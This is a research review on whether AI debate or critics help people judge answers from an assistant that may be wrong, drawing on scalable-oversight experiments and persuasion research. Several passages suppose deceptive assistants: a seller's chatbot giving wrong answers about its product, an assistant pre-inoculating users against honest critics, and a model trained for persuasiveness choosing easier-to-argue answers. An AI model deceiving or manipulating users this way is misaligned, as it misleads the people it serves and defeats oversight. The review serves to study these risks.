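Suppose 1,000 users each ask one question of an assistant that is right 90% of the time. By the same figures, of the 900 users whose questions it gets right, 755 would end with the right answer after hearing the assistant alone and 631 after a debate. Of the 100 whose questions it gets wrong, 37 would end with the right answer after hearing the assistant alone and 70 after a debate. Debate would therefore leave 33 more users with the right answer when the assistant is wrong, but 124 fewer when it is right.

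That could still be worthwhile if being misled by the assistant did about four times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. With an assistant that was right 95% of the time, being misled would have to do about eight times as much harm. As assistants become more accurate, a debate on every question gets harder to justify.

The calculation changes if the assistant is working against the user, because its errors are then not random. A supplement seller's chatbot could answer 99% of health questions correctly but always give the wrong answer about the supplement. On that question, users would do far better if the chatbot had an opponent (70% against 37% without one). Its correct answers would also give users a reason to trust the wrong one. Holding debates only on questions where the assistant's owner has an interest, or where a mistake would do serious harm, would keep most of the protection and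 lose little accuracy elsewhere. Someone other than the owner would have to choose those questions.

### When the AI picks its own side

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two arrangements more directly, although the judges were AI models. The Google DeepMind experiment used nine sets of two-choice questions. Some were about an article the judge couldn't read, some tested knowledge or reasoning, such as mathematics, and some came with an image. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, did the arguing, and most of the judges were weaker models.

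The researchers also asked the model each question directly and used the sessions in which it had happened to argue for its own answer as a stand-in for open consultancy. In the matching open debate, one advocate argues for the model's own answer and the other opposes it. The model's answer was right on 88% of the questions about articles, 84% of the knowledge and reasoning questions and 71% of the questions with images.

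AI judges who heard only one AI followed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they did slightly worse when the model's answer was right, as it was on most questions, and much better when it was wrong. On average, judges were at least as accurate without an opponent. They were more accurate without one on the questions about articles. On the other questions, the strongest judge did equally well either way, and weaker judges did better without an opponent. The COVID-19 figures imply the same trade-off for people, with an opponent lowering accuracy when the AI is right and raising it when the AI is wrong.

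Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that judges did worse against a model defending its own wrong answer than against one assigned a wrong answer to defend. They suggest that the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average for the judge too. If the same were true of the COVID-19 claims, and users were right only 20% of the time instead of 37% when the assistant erred, the break-even point would rise from 70% to 78%. But debate might also do worse on those harder questions, which would lower the break-even point again.

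Fabien Roger, who had proposed open consultancy, wasn't surprised that it failed when the model was mistaken. In the forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, he described it as a way to extract what a model believes, which can't catch the model's own errors. He was more interested in what happens if developers train a model to be as convincing as possible and let it choose its side. The model might keep arguing for what it believes, or it might learn to pick whichever answer is easier to make convincing. Companies train chatbots partly on what people like to hear, so an assistant that starts out accurate may not stay candid.

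### How people use an assistant that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, put people in roughly the position of a chatbot user. Each of their 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed alone, then chatted with an AI assistant for as long as they liked and answered again. They knew that the assistant was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the assistant's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

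Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the assistant's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying them. Participants were right in 72 of the 192 conversations (37.5%) about questions the assistant had got wrong. In 20 of those 72, the assistant gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both.

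In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people checked claims based on Wikipedia that others had written to be deceptive. One group read a short explanation by ChatGPT of why each claim was true or false, and ChatGPT's verdict was right 78% of the time. The table compares these results with those of the COVID-19 experiment. The 82% figure for Recchia and colleagues is derived from their overall accuracy.

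| Experiment | How often the single AI was right | People right when it was right | People right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 49% | 84% | 37% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 75% | 82% | 38% |
| Si and colleagues | 78% | 87% | 35% |

The figures are probably so close partly by luck, since the questions and the AI models differed, and half of the participants in the second row had also read arguments for both answers. They still give some support to the assumption behind the break-even estimate, because people who heard from an AI that was right three times in four followed it to a wrong answer about as often as people whose AI was right half the time.

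In an earlier, more encouraging result, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people chatting with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or the same people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond one exchange with the assistant were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the assistant. That strategy works as long as users know things the model doesn't, which will happen less often as models improve.

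### Showing the case for and against

A company could get part of the benefit of debate by having one model write the best case for each answer and showing the user both, with no rebuttals. Recchia and colleagues gave such a pair of arguments to half of their participants before the chat. That group's final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other group, and the planned tests found no reliable overall benefit. But on questions that the assistant got wrong, participants who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate (p < 0.001). The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

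This is a better tradeoff than the COVID-19 calculation gives for a full debate, because the extra arguments helped participants when the assistant was wrong without visibly lowering their average accuracy. They may have lost little when the assistant was right because they could still ask what it thought. However, their confidence matched their accuracy less well than the other group's (Brier scores of 0.376 and 0.329, where lower is better), so they had a poorer sense of when to trust themselves.

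Si and colleagues also tried explanations for and against each claim. These reduced people's reliance on wrong explanations but didn't make them significantly more accurate than people who read Wikipedia passages from a search tool. The generated cases could be poor. For example, ChatGPT argued against the true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. It counted proposed missions as visits and said that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and a current one would probably make a false case sound much better.

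When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read the passages judged 54% of claims correctly, compared with 35% for people who read a single explanation. Those who read the passages also took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. There were only 16 people in each group, so these figures are imprecise. Looking things up isn't a dependable safeguard either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. This happened whether or not the AI suggested how to check its claims.

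### Adding a single critique

An opponent that must disagree attacks right answers as hard as wrong ones, which lowers accuracy when the assistant is right. A critic that is free to agree can avoid much of this loss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared this arrangement with open consultancy. In the three model pairings where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected right answers about as often as they did without the critic.

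The successful pairings had a critic that was better than the judge at classifying answers, and a judge that checked what the critic said. Where the critic failed to help, its presence seemed to make the judge do less of its own reasoning. In one of those pairings, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the disagreement as if the two models were witnesses. Users could easily do the same. For example, they might read that the sleep supplement trial had no placebo group and choose whom to believe without opening the trial or asking about it.

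Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, letting the two models reply to each other left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. Three rounds of argument also worked no better than one in the 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues. These results fit poorly with the theory behind debate, which relies on repeated challenges to expose lies. But both results come from AI judges reading arguments by models that hadn't been trained to debate, and a model trained to win might hide the flaws in its argument too well for one objection to expose them.

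When *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gave the judge two independent consultants on programming problems instead of one, the gap with debate remained. This was because the second consultant argued for its own answer and, unlike the critic in a debate, did not check the first one's work.

The gain depended on the judge's instructions, and in one pairing it fell from 14 points to 7 when the instructions were simpler. A company could still use the test the researchers propose to measure, before launch, whether its critic spots wrong answers better than its users do. It could do this for questions about drug doses, which have answers to check against, but not for questions about how to vote.

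### Warning users about the assistant

The simplest protection is a one-sentence warning, and the best recent test of one concerned political bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

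Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the political party they opposed. The strongest version added true facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely abandoned their view dropped from 34% to 22%. A general notice that AI systems may be biased and shouldn't be treated as authorities had no detectable effect.

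In this experiment the AI argued for the expert consensus, so the warning made people less likely to accept a correction. People who read the strongest version of the warning wrote more and argued back more, but it didn't help them judge whether the AI's arguments were good. The warning might reduce a dishonest assistant's influence just as much, although DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test that.

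If a warning had weakened the lone advocate in the COVID-19 experiment by the same 28% in both directions, judges who heard a false case would have been right about 44% of the time instead of 37%, and those who heard a true case about 78% instead of 84%. Debate brought judges to 70%, so even a warning that worked would protect them much less against a lying assistant than debate did. This estimate assumes that a warning about party politics would have the same effect on claims about masks, which is doubtful.

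The strongest warning also made people trust chatbots slightly less in general and less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A company that relied on such warnings could make its users less open to a second advocate as well.

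## What persuasion research says about two-sided messages

An assistant can bring up the other side without an opponent, simply by mentioning it. Persuasion researchers have studied speakers who do this since the 1940s, and they sort messages by how the speaker treats the opposing case. *How message appeals and prior product use influence information processing* sets out the usual categories. Suppose an assistant wants the user to buy the sleep supplement:

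- A **one-sided message** ignores the opposing case. "People in the trial fell asleep 12 minutes sooner, so the supplement is worth trying."
- A **non-refutational two-sided message** mentions the opposing case and leaves it standing. "The trial had no placebo group, but people in it fell asleep 12 minutes sooner, so the supplement is worth trying."
- A **refutational two-sided message** also answers the opposing case. "The trial had no placebo group, but people who didn't know their dose fell asleep sooner the more they took, which a placebo effect wouldn't explain."

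All three messages argue for the same conclusion, and the supplement's seller could write any of them, whereas in a debate someone else writes the opposing case.

### The wartime experiments

During the Second World War, the psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield studied how to persuade American soldiers that the war against Japan would be long. They reported in 1949 that a one-sided message worked better on men who already agreed, and a two-sided message on men who didn't. Researchers at the time thought that mentioning objections might plant doubts, but they also considered it fairer and noted that listeners might already know the objections or hear them later.

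In a 1953 experiment, Lumsdaine and Irving Janis tested whether one-sided and two-sided messages still persuade listeners who later hear the opposing case. Students heard either a one-sided or a two-sided talk claiming that the Soviet Union would not be able to produce atomic bombs in large numbers for years. About a week later, some students from each group heard a talk arguing the opposite. The two versions worked about equally well among students who heard only the first talk. Among those who also heard the second, the effect of the one-sided version almost disappeared, while most of the effect of the two-sided version survived.

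Given this result, a second advocate should easily win back a user who has heard only a misleading assistant's one-sided case for the supplement. But if the assistant has already raised and answered the objections, it may have made the user resistant to the second advocate, even if its answers were poor.

### How much refutation adds

Later researchers repeated the comparison with many topics and audiences. In *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990), refutational messages consistently persuaded more than one-sided ones, and one-sided ones more than non-refutational ones, across 17 messages. Mike Allen found the same order when he pooled the published experiments in 1991.

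In 1999, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe published a larger meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments. His *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives the average effects as correlations, where zero means the two kinds of message persuade equally well.

| Compared with a one-sided message | Average effect on persuasion | Topics other than advertising | Advertising |
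|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational | +0.08 (42 studies) | More persuasive and more credible | No reliable difference, but few studies |
| Non-refutational | −0.05 (65 studies) | Less persuasive, equally credible | Equally persuasive, more credible |

These effects are small. By a standard conversion, a correlation of 0.08 means that a typical person who hears the refutational message is more persuaded than about 56% of those who hear the one-sided message. The effects also vary widely. Across both kinds of two-sided message, the average correlation is almost exactly zero, and a new experiment could plausibly find one anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27. Adding more evidence to a message has a larger and more consistent effect, averaging 0.23 over 31 comparisons. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the most persuasive partners made the most factual claims.

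O'Keefe found that neither the audience's initial position nor its education made much difference to which kind of message worked better. His results therefore don't support the wartime finding about people who already agree or disagree.

Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis found that two-sided advertisements, which admit a drawback, seemed more credible and made people more willing to buy. However, Eisend counted several results from the same participants, so the results are not all independent evidence. Advertisers also choose which drawback to admit, and will usually pick a minor one.

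An assistant that honestly mentions a weakness it can't explain away will be slightly less persuasive than one that doesn't mention it, while an assistant that raises only the objections it can answer will be slightly more persuasive. If a company trains its assistant on what convinces people, the assistant may learn to raise only those objections. A user who hears "some people worry about the lack of a placebo group, but..." can't tell whether the assistant picked that worry because it mattered or because it was easy to dismiss.

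O'Keefe is more hopeful. He points out that several habits of good argument also make a speaker more persuasive, including stating the conclusion (a correlation of about 0.10), naming sources (0.07) and spelling out the reasoning (0.14). Most studies of naming sources used good sources, and the few that used poor ones gave inconsistent results. But a dishonest advocate can also name reputable sources and spell out its reasoning.

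He also reviews a finding that gives truth a clearer advantage, which is that strong arguments persuade more than weak ones, and the gap widens when listeners think harder. Experimenters often make people think harder by choosing a topic that affects them personally. Someone about to spend money on the supplement may therefore weigh two advocates' arguments more carefully than a paid participant with nothing at stake. But users who have already bought it have a reason to defend their choice, which could have the opposite effect.

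### People who already hold a firm view

Two-sided messages may have an advantage among people with strong opinions that O'Keefe's average doesn't show. *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2024) reports three studies with 963 people, which found that two-sided messages could make those with strong attitudes more open to the contrary position. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* cites similar evidence that two-sided corrections of misinformation worked especially well on the people who believed it most strongly, partly because they appreciated that the source had acknowledged their view.

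*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) measured belief, rather than just openness to a position, among 1,124 people who thought homeopathy worked. Participants read about individual studies that favoured homeopathy and about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the third experiment, one group read only about the consensus. More people gave up their belief in that group than in any of the four groups that also read about the favourable studies, and the difference was significant for three of the four. Only the consensus itself refuted the favourable studies, so the result agrees with the older evidence on non-refutational messages.

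The fourth group, which did nearly as well as the one that read only about the consensus, read the favourable studies first, then rated how trustworthy research on homeopathy was, and then learned what the research as a whole had found. Having just called the research trustworthy, they may have found its overall findings awkward to dismiss. Among participants who gave this rating between the two texts, the share who stopped believing in homeopathy was 18 percentage points higher when the favourable studies came first than when the consensus did. The order made no reliable difference among those who didn't give the rating.

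The homeopathy result suggests that asking listeners for their opinion partway through a debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed, can itself change the verdict and make the order of the speeches matter when it otherwise wouldn't. A company could use such questions to help users think or to steer them.

### Inoculation

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire explained why hearing a weak form of an opposing argument might protect people from a stronger one, comparing the effect to a vaccine. According to *Immunizing with information*, the argument must be too weak to change the person's mind but strong enough to provoke a defence. The person then starts counter-arguing, or raising and refuting further arguments on the issue without help. McGuire worked mainly with beliefs that people had never heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing their teeth. People who already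 know the arguments about vaccines or election fraud may benefit less from hearing a weak version of them.

Researchers now use inoculation, often called prebunking, against misinformation by refuting a false claim before people meet it in full. A 2026 meta-analysis by Sander van der Linden, Almog Simchon and Stephan Lewandowsky found that inoculation helps people tell reliable from unreliable information. Van der Linden and Lewandowsky are leading advocates of the technique, so a replication by other researchers would be useful.

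In the largest recent test of prebunking written by AI, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*) recruited 5,432 registered voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. They assigned each person one of two topics, votes by non-citizens or errors in the voter rolls. About nine in ten talked with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the rest read an article written by the same model. For the treatment group, the chatbot or article explained what was wrong with two rumours on the assigned topic. For the control group, it covered neutral subjects such as planning when to vote. Everyone then read two short published articles that made the false claims, and rated their agreement with each rumour from 0 to 10.

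After people read the articles, agreement with the rumours rose by about 0.19 points in the control group and fell by about 0.13 in the treatment group, a difference of 0.32 points. When 4,385 of the participants answered again after the election, one to three weeks later, the difference was 0.20 points. Before the experiment, Republicans agreed with the rumours about 4.5 points more than Democrats did, so the immediate effect was about one-fourteenth of the gap between the parties. The experiment used GPT-4o, and current models might do better.

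The prebunking also reduced agreement with rumours on the topic participants had not been assigned, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. Linegar and colleagues see this as broader resistance to misinformation. But all the rumours they asked about were false, so the study can't show whether people became better at telling true allegations from false ones or just more sceptical of allegations about elections. Confidence that votes in the national election would be counted correctly rose by 0.16 points, but after the election the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from zero.

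Linegar and colleagues used inoculation to defend the truth, but a dishonest assistant could use it too. The assistant selling the supplement might tell the user, "You'll probably hear that the trial had no placebo group. Critics say that about every natural product." When the honest advocate later makes that point, the user will already have a reason to ignore it. If the advocates in a debate write their openings at the same time, neither can tailor an inoculation to the other's actual opening. But a user's regular assistant could have been inoculating them for months before the debate.

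### Why people argue less with an AI

Inoculation is supposed to work by making people argue back, but they seem to do this less in a conversation with an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments that he ran with S. Jung and published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial position.

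People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said this was because an AI can't really hold an opinion or because its position is fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to change the AI's mind, and that not defending their own view made them more open to the opposing one.

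Another reason may be that people consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. According to Stanford (2025), a study by Tormala and Lu found that this makes people more receptive to messages against their own view when they are told that an AI wrote them. This suggests that users might be more guarded with two AIs openly labelled as advocates than with one assistant, because an advocate is clearly trying to persuade them. But under the other explanation, they may still think it pointless to argue with either advocate.

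Chatbot users know they are talking to an AI, unlike the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so users' reluctance to argue could add to the advantage those experiments measured. But exercise times are a low-stakes subject, and people may defend a political or medical belief more vigorously.

A second AI could raise objections that the user lets pass, and it would have no reason to think arguing was pointless. It could also keep arguing after the first AI had given a plausible answer, when many people would stop.

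If people resist later persuasion because they have worked out their own replies, watching two AIs argue may leave them no better prepared for the next conversation. The election study offers some reassurance, since people who only read an article came to doubt the rumours about as much as those who talked to the chatbot. But the article group had only 624 people, too few to detect a small difference. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, by contrast, questioning the assistant themselves helped many participants escape its mistakes.

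A debate product could ask the user to question each advocate before giving a verdict. Asking about specific evidence might help users judge the arguments better than DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning did.

### One source or two rivals

The research on two-sided messages measures how far listeners move toward the speaker's conclusion, whether or not it is true. A refutational message scores well if it makes more people buy a supplement, even a useless one. O'Keefe's +0.08 is therefore not evidence that hearing both sides leads people to the truth.

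The speaker in those experiments also chooses which objections the audience hears and how strong they sound, whereas in a debate the rival does. If the first advocate answers a weak version of the objection about the placebo group, the second can state it properly and point out that the first avoided it. Both advocates will write refutational messages, so any small gain from refutation should largely cancel out.

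Political scientists have studied what happens when the two sides come from rival sources. Their experiments usually concern framing, or presenting an issue so that one consideration stands out. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman asked people about a proposal to limit a city's growth. One frame in favour stressed preserving open space, and one against stressed higher housing costs. Each frame moved opinion toward its side when people saw it alone. When people saw two equally strong opposing frames, their opinions ended up close to those of people who had seen neither.

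Chong and Druckman found that a strong frame usually beat a weak one. Repeating the weak frame didn't help it, and sometimes a weak frame pushed people further toward the strong one it opposed. This is good news if an assistant's main advantage is how much it can write. But Chong and Druckman identified the strong frames by asking other people beforehand how effective each one was, so a strong frame is one that people find compelling, and it may not be accurate or even relevant.

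If two advocates cancelled each other out, the user would be protected from manipulation but would learn nothing. That would be reasonable for a question about values, where the aim is to leave the user's own judgement intact, but on a factual question it would leave the user's mistakes uncorrected. The COVID-19 debates did more than this, because they made judges more accurate. In the detective debates, the advocates seem to have come closer to cancelling each other out, perhaps because neither had evidence that the other lacked.

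People in Chong and Druckman's experiment read a case for open space and a case about housing costs, with no rebuttal to either. The results are therefore a better guide to a product that shows two prepared cases side by side than to one in which the advocates reply to each other.

The timing of the messages also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the message they had seen last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the first message and formed an opinion as they read it tended to keep that opinion. For most users, then, a second advocate would do the most good in the same conversation as the first. If the user goes back to the supplement seller's chatbot the next morning, its message will be the most recent one and will probably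 carry more weight.

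## Doubt, polarization and backfire after hearing both sides

A second advocate could also leave a user worse off. Suppose a parent asks whether a childhood vaccine causes autism, and one AI argues that it does while another argues that it doesn't. A parent who already suspected a link might defend that suspicion against the second AI and end up surer of it. This is called backfire, a shift of belief away from the evidence or argument a person has just seen. If many parents watched the debate, the worried and the unworried might move further apart, which is polarization. A parent who was rightly confident in the vaccine might also come away thinking the question is open. Critics of false balance worry about this last harm, manufactured doubt, which can happen even when nobody is stubborn or hostile.

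Reducing one of these harms can cause another. If a debate made every parent less sure of their view, worried and unworried parents would move closer together. Someone measuring polarization would count that as a success, even though the unworried parents would have lost confidence in something true.

### Backfire

The idea that balanced evidence can harden opinions goes back to an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they don't. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and afterwards said their views had become stronger.

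The set-up is close to a two-sided debate, since people with firm opinions saw one case for each answer. But the students reported how much they thought their opinions had changed. When later researchers asked people for their opinions directly, before and after, they often found that people still read the evidence in a biased way but did not harden their views. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock retested the idea in three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no backfire in any of them.

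In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives became more likely to believe Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction of that claim. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They deliberately chose many issues that divided the parties, but found none on which corrections reliably backfired. In a 2021 review, Nyhan concluded that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, and that the bigger problem is that the improvement fades.

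Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found a similar result with an AI persuader. He asked 811 Americans how far the United States should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win), and excluded those who chose the midpoint of 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. The rest talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. The chatbot argued for the midpoint with some of them, and was instructed to discuss the topic with the others without changing their minds. Some people in each group moved further from the midpoint afterwards, but those who had heard arguments against their view did so no more often than the others. The second group was needed for comparison because some people give a different answer when asked again, whatever they have heard. The debates that Rahman and colleagues ran didn't backfire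 on average among COVID-19 sceptics either, who gained about as much accuracy as the mainstream judges.

The biased reading that the 1979 students showed has held up better than the hardening of their views, and it could reduce what users learn from a debate, because they may underrate the advocate who disagrees with them or skip its messages. *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking to measure how long people looked at text that agreed or disagreed with their opinion. Each participant explored eight social topics, four through a debate among AI characters with different views and four through search results that gave evidence for and against. Participants gave their opinions before and after.

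The debate did not draw significantly more attention to opposing views than the search results did, and it didn't change beliefs more. Shi and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the debate was less effective, because its messages were shorter and easier to read, so people may have needed less time to take them in. Participants who knew a topic well paid less attention to the opposing side of the debate, partly because the later rounds often offered them nothing good. People with a strong general tendency to seek agreement looked less at opposing views, but this tendency influenced their reading less in the debate than in the search results.

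For most users, then, a debate may do no more to overcome biased reading than a page of sources for and against, which costs less to produce. However, Shi and colleagues' characters were designed to present different viewpoints on controversial topics, and the experiment did not measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

### Polarization

The best-known evidence that hearing the other side can polarize people is a 2018 study of Twitter users. Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Republicans and Democrats to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from prominent people on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative, while Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, though the Democrats' change could have been due to chance.

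Unlike a debate, the month of partisan posts was not written to answer a question, gave followers no way to ask for evidence, and came from politicians and commentators they might already have disliked. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, suggest that this kind of passive exposure can deepen polarization, while an exchange that lets people respond may make them more open.

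Their own experiment gives limited support to this view. In it, 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps protect the environment with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, a much older model than today's. The chatbot always disagreed with the participant, always agreed, or offered one argument on each side. Stated opinions changed for 59% of participants with the disagreeing chatbot, 33% with the agreeing one and 31% with the balanced one. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. Much of the movement may have been noise, because any change of answer counted, including a change to "not sure", and a third of the people whose chatbot always agreed with them also changed their answer.

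Participants also trusted the disagreeing chatbot least, rating it 4.56 on a seven-point scale, against 5.49 for the balanced one and 5.17 for the agreeing one. This may be partly because it had to oppose whatever the participant said. When one participant questioned the chatbot, it adopted her opinion, and she concluded that it was unreliable. Song and colleagues propose giving each viewpoint its own chatbot so that none has to switch sides. Two AI advocates with fixed sides would do this, but the experiment did not include that setup, and users might still have less trust in the one that disagrees with them.

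Participants who heard Walter's persuader argue for the midpoint ended up about 0.4 scale points closer to it than the comparison group. The gap between liberals' and conservatives' average positions shrank by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58. The effect on distance from the midpoint was still detectable a month later among the 70% who answered a follow-up survey. Participants who heard the persuader enjoyed the conversation less and trusted the chatbot less than the comparison group did.

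In Walter's second experiment, on immigration, AI conversations did no better than human persuaders or a page listing the same arguments. Distance from the midpoint fell most among people who read the page, though the differences among the three groups could be chance. The experiment had no untreated group. Walter had again excluded people who started at the midpoint, so some of the others would probably have drifted toward it without any persuasion.

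These trials are weak evidence for two-sided debate, because each participant heard a single AI arguing for the middle. Their measure also suits only some questions. Bringing people together is a reasonable goal on how much aid to send to Ukraine. But vaccines do not cause autism, and a chatbot that moved people who are confident of this toward the midpoint between the camps would be creating unwarranted doubt.

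Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested more directly whether adversarial debate makes people hold their views more firmly. They had 527 Americans argue about issues such as postal voting, either for their own view or against it. Most argued with a chatbot that took the other side, in an adversarial debate or a collaborative discussion. The rest wrote an essay alone. The researchers predicted that people defending their own view would be more polarized after a debate than after a discussion.

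Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference in depolarization between discussions and debates with a chatbot. The gap between how participants rated people who agreed with them and people who didn't shrank by 0.27 standard deviations after the discussions and 0.34 after the debates. Participants who argued for their own view depolarized more than those who had to argue against it, contrary to what earlier classroom studies of debating had suggested. Zhu and colleagues think most of the effect came from the chatbot supplying the opposing arguments.

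Only 58 people wrote essays, so the comparison between arguing with an AI and arguing alone is uncertain. People who argued their own view with the chatbot also expressed less support for democratic norms afterwards than those who wrote essays for their own view. Participants were debating, while a user presented with two advocates would mostly be reading, so the result is most relevant to a product that lets the user challenge the advocate they disagree with.

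Party labels may matter more than the tone of the exchange. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue they had picked with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed, one from the other party that agreed reduced the gap in warmth toward the two parties by 11%, and one from the participant's own party that disagreed reduced it by 7%. The 7% reduction came mainly from people feeling cooler toward their own side.

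Participants' positions did not change, and nearly all the effects had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed with participants didn't increase hostility. It may have reduced hostility a little, but the reduction disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

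A company that presented its advocates as a Democrat and a Republican, each arguing the usual party line, would lose the surprise that seems to have helped in this experiment, so unlabelled advocates look safer. More generally, these conversations with AI give no sign that hearing the other side pushes political groups apart. But the conversations were short and the chatbots were mostly polite, so months of hearing an aggressive advocate for the other side could still do harm.

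### Doubt about established facts

Of the three harms, manufactured doubt has the strongest evidence, at least for factual questions where experts largely agree. Much of that evidence comes from research on false balance in journalism.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed 393 people a statement about economics with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Two of the statements had broad support. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The other two divided the panel. For example, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

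Half of the participants saw only the percentages. The others also read one short comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. The comments hardly changed how people saw the divided issues, but they made the broad agreement on the other two issues look much weaker. People who read them were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments made no reliable difference to perceived agreement.

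The participants had the exact numbers, which were all they needed to discount the dissenting comment, and they also knew how Koehler had chosen the comments. This is discouraging for a debate product that tries to prevent doubt by telling the user that each advocate argues for an assigned side. A careful user would infer nothing about the evidence from the presence of an advocate for a link between vaccines and autism, since the system would have created one whatever the evidence was. But Koehler cites earlier research showing that people often fail to allow for how someone selected the evidence they see.

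The distortion was small in some tests. In three earlier experiments, Koehler asked people to estimate the overall scores of unnamed films from counts of good, mixed and bad reviews. When people also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst, the gap between their estimates for good and mediocre films shrank. On a 100-point scale, it shrank by only about one point in two of the experiments and by nearly five in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the score. Users of a debate would also have to read the advocates' messages closely. Koehler suggests that a more vivid presentation, such as a video of two experts debating, might distort people's impressions further.

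He was studying people's perceptions of expert opinion rather than their own beliefs. When he asked how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, the effect of the comments was too small to distinguish from chance. What people think experts believe can still influence their own views. Cook (2016), in *Closing the “consensus gap” by communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, calls perceived agreement among scientists a "gateway belief" and reports that the public sees substantial disagreement among climate scientists about human-caused warming, although those scientists have a consensus.

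Studies of vaccine reporting come closer to the parent's question. Graham Dixon, Christopher Clarke and their colleagues gave people newspaper articles on vaccines and autism. Some articles reported only the scientific view that there is no link, and others added claims that there is one. According to Koehler's review, readers of the articles with both views thought experts were less certain and more divided. Other news research he describes had more mixed results. In one study, comments from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. In another, conflicting articles made one topic seem more uncertain and another less so.

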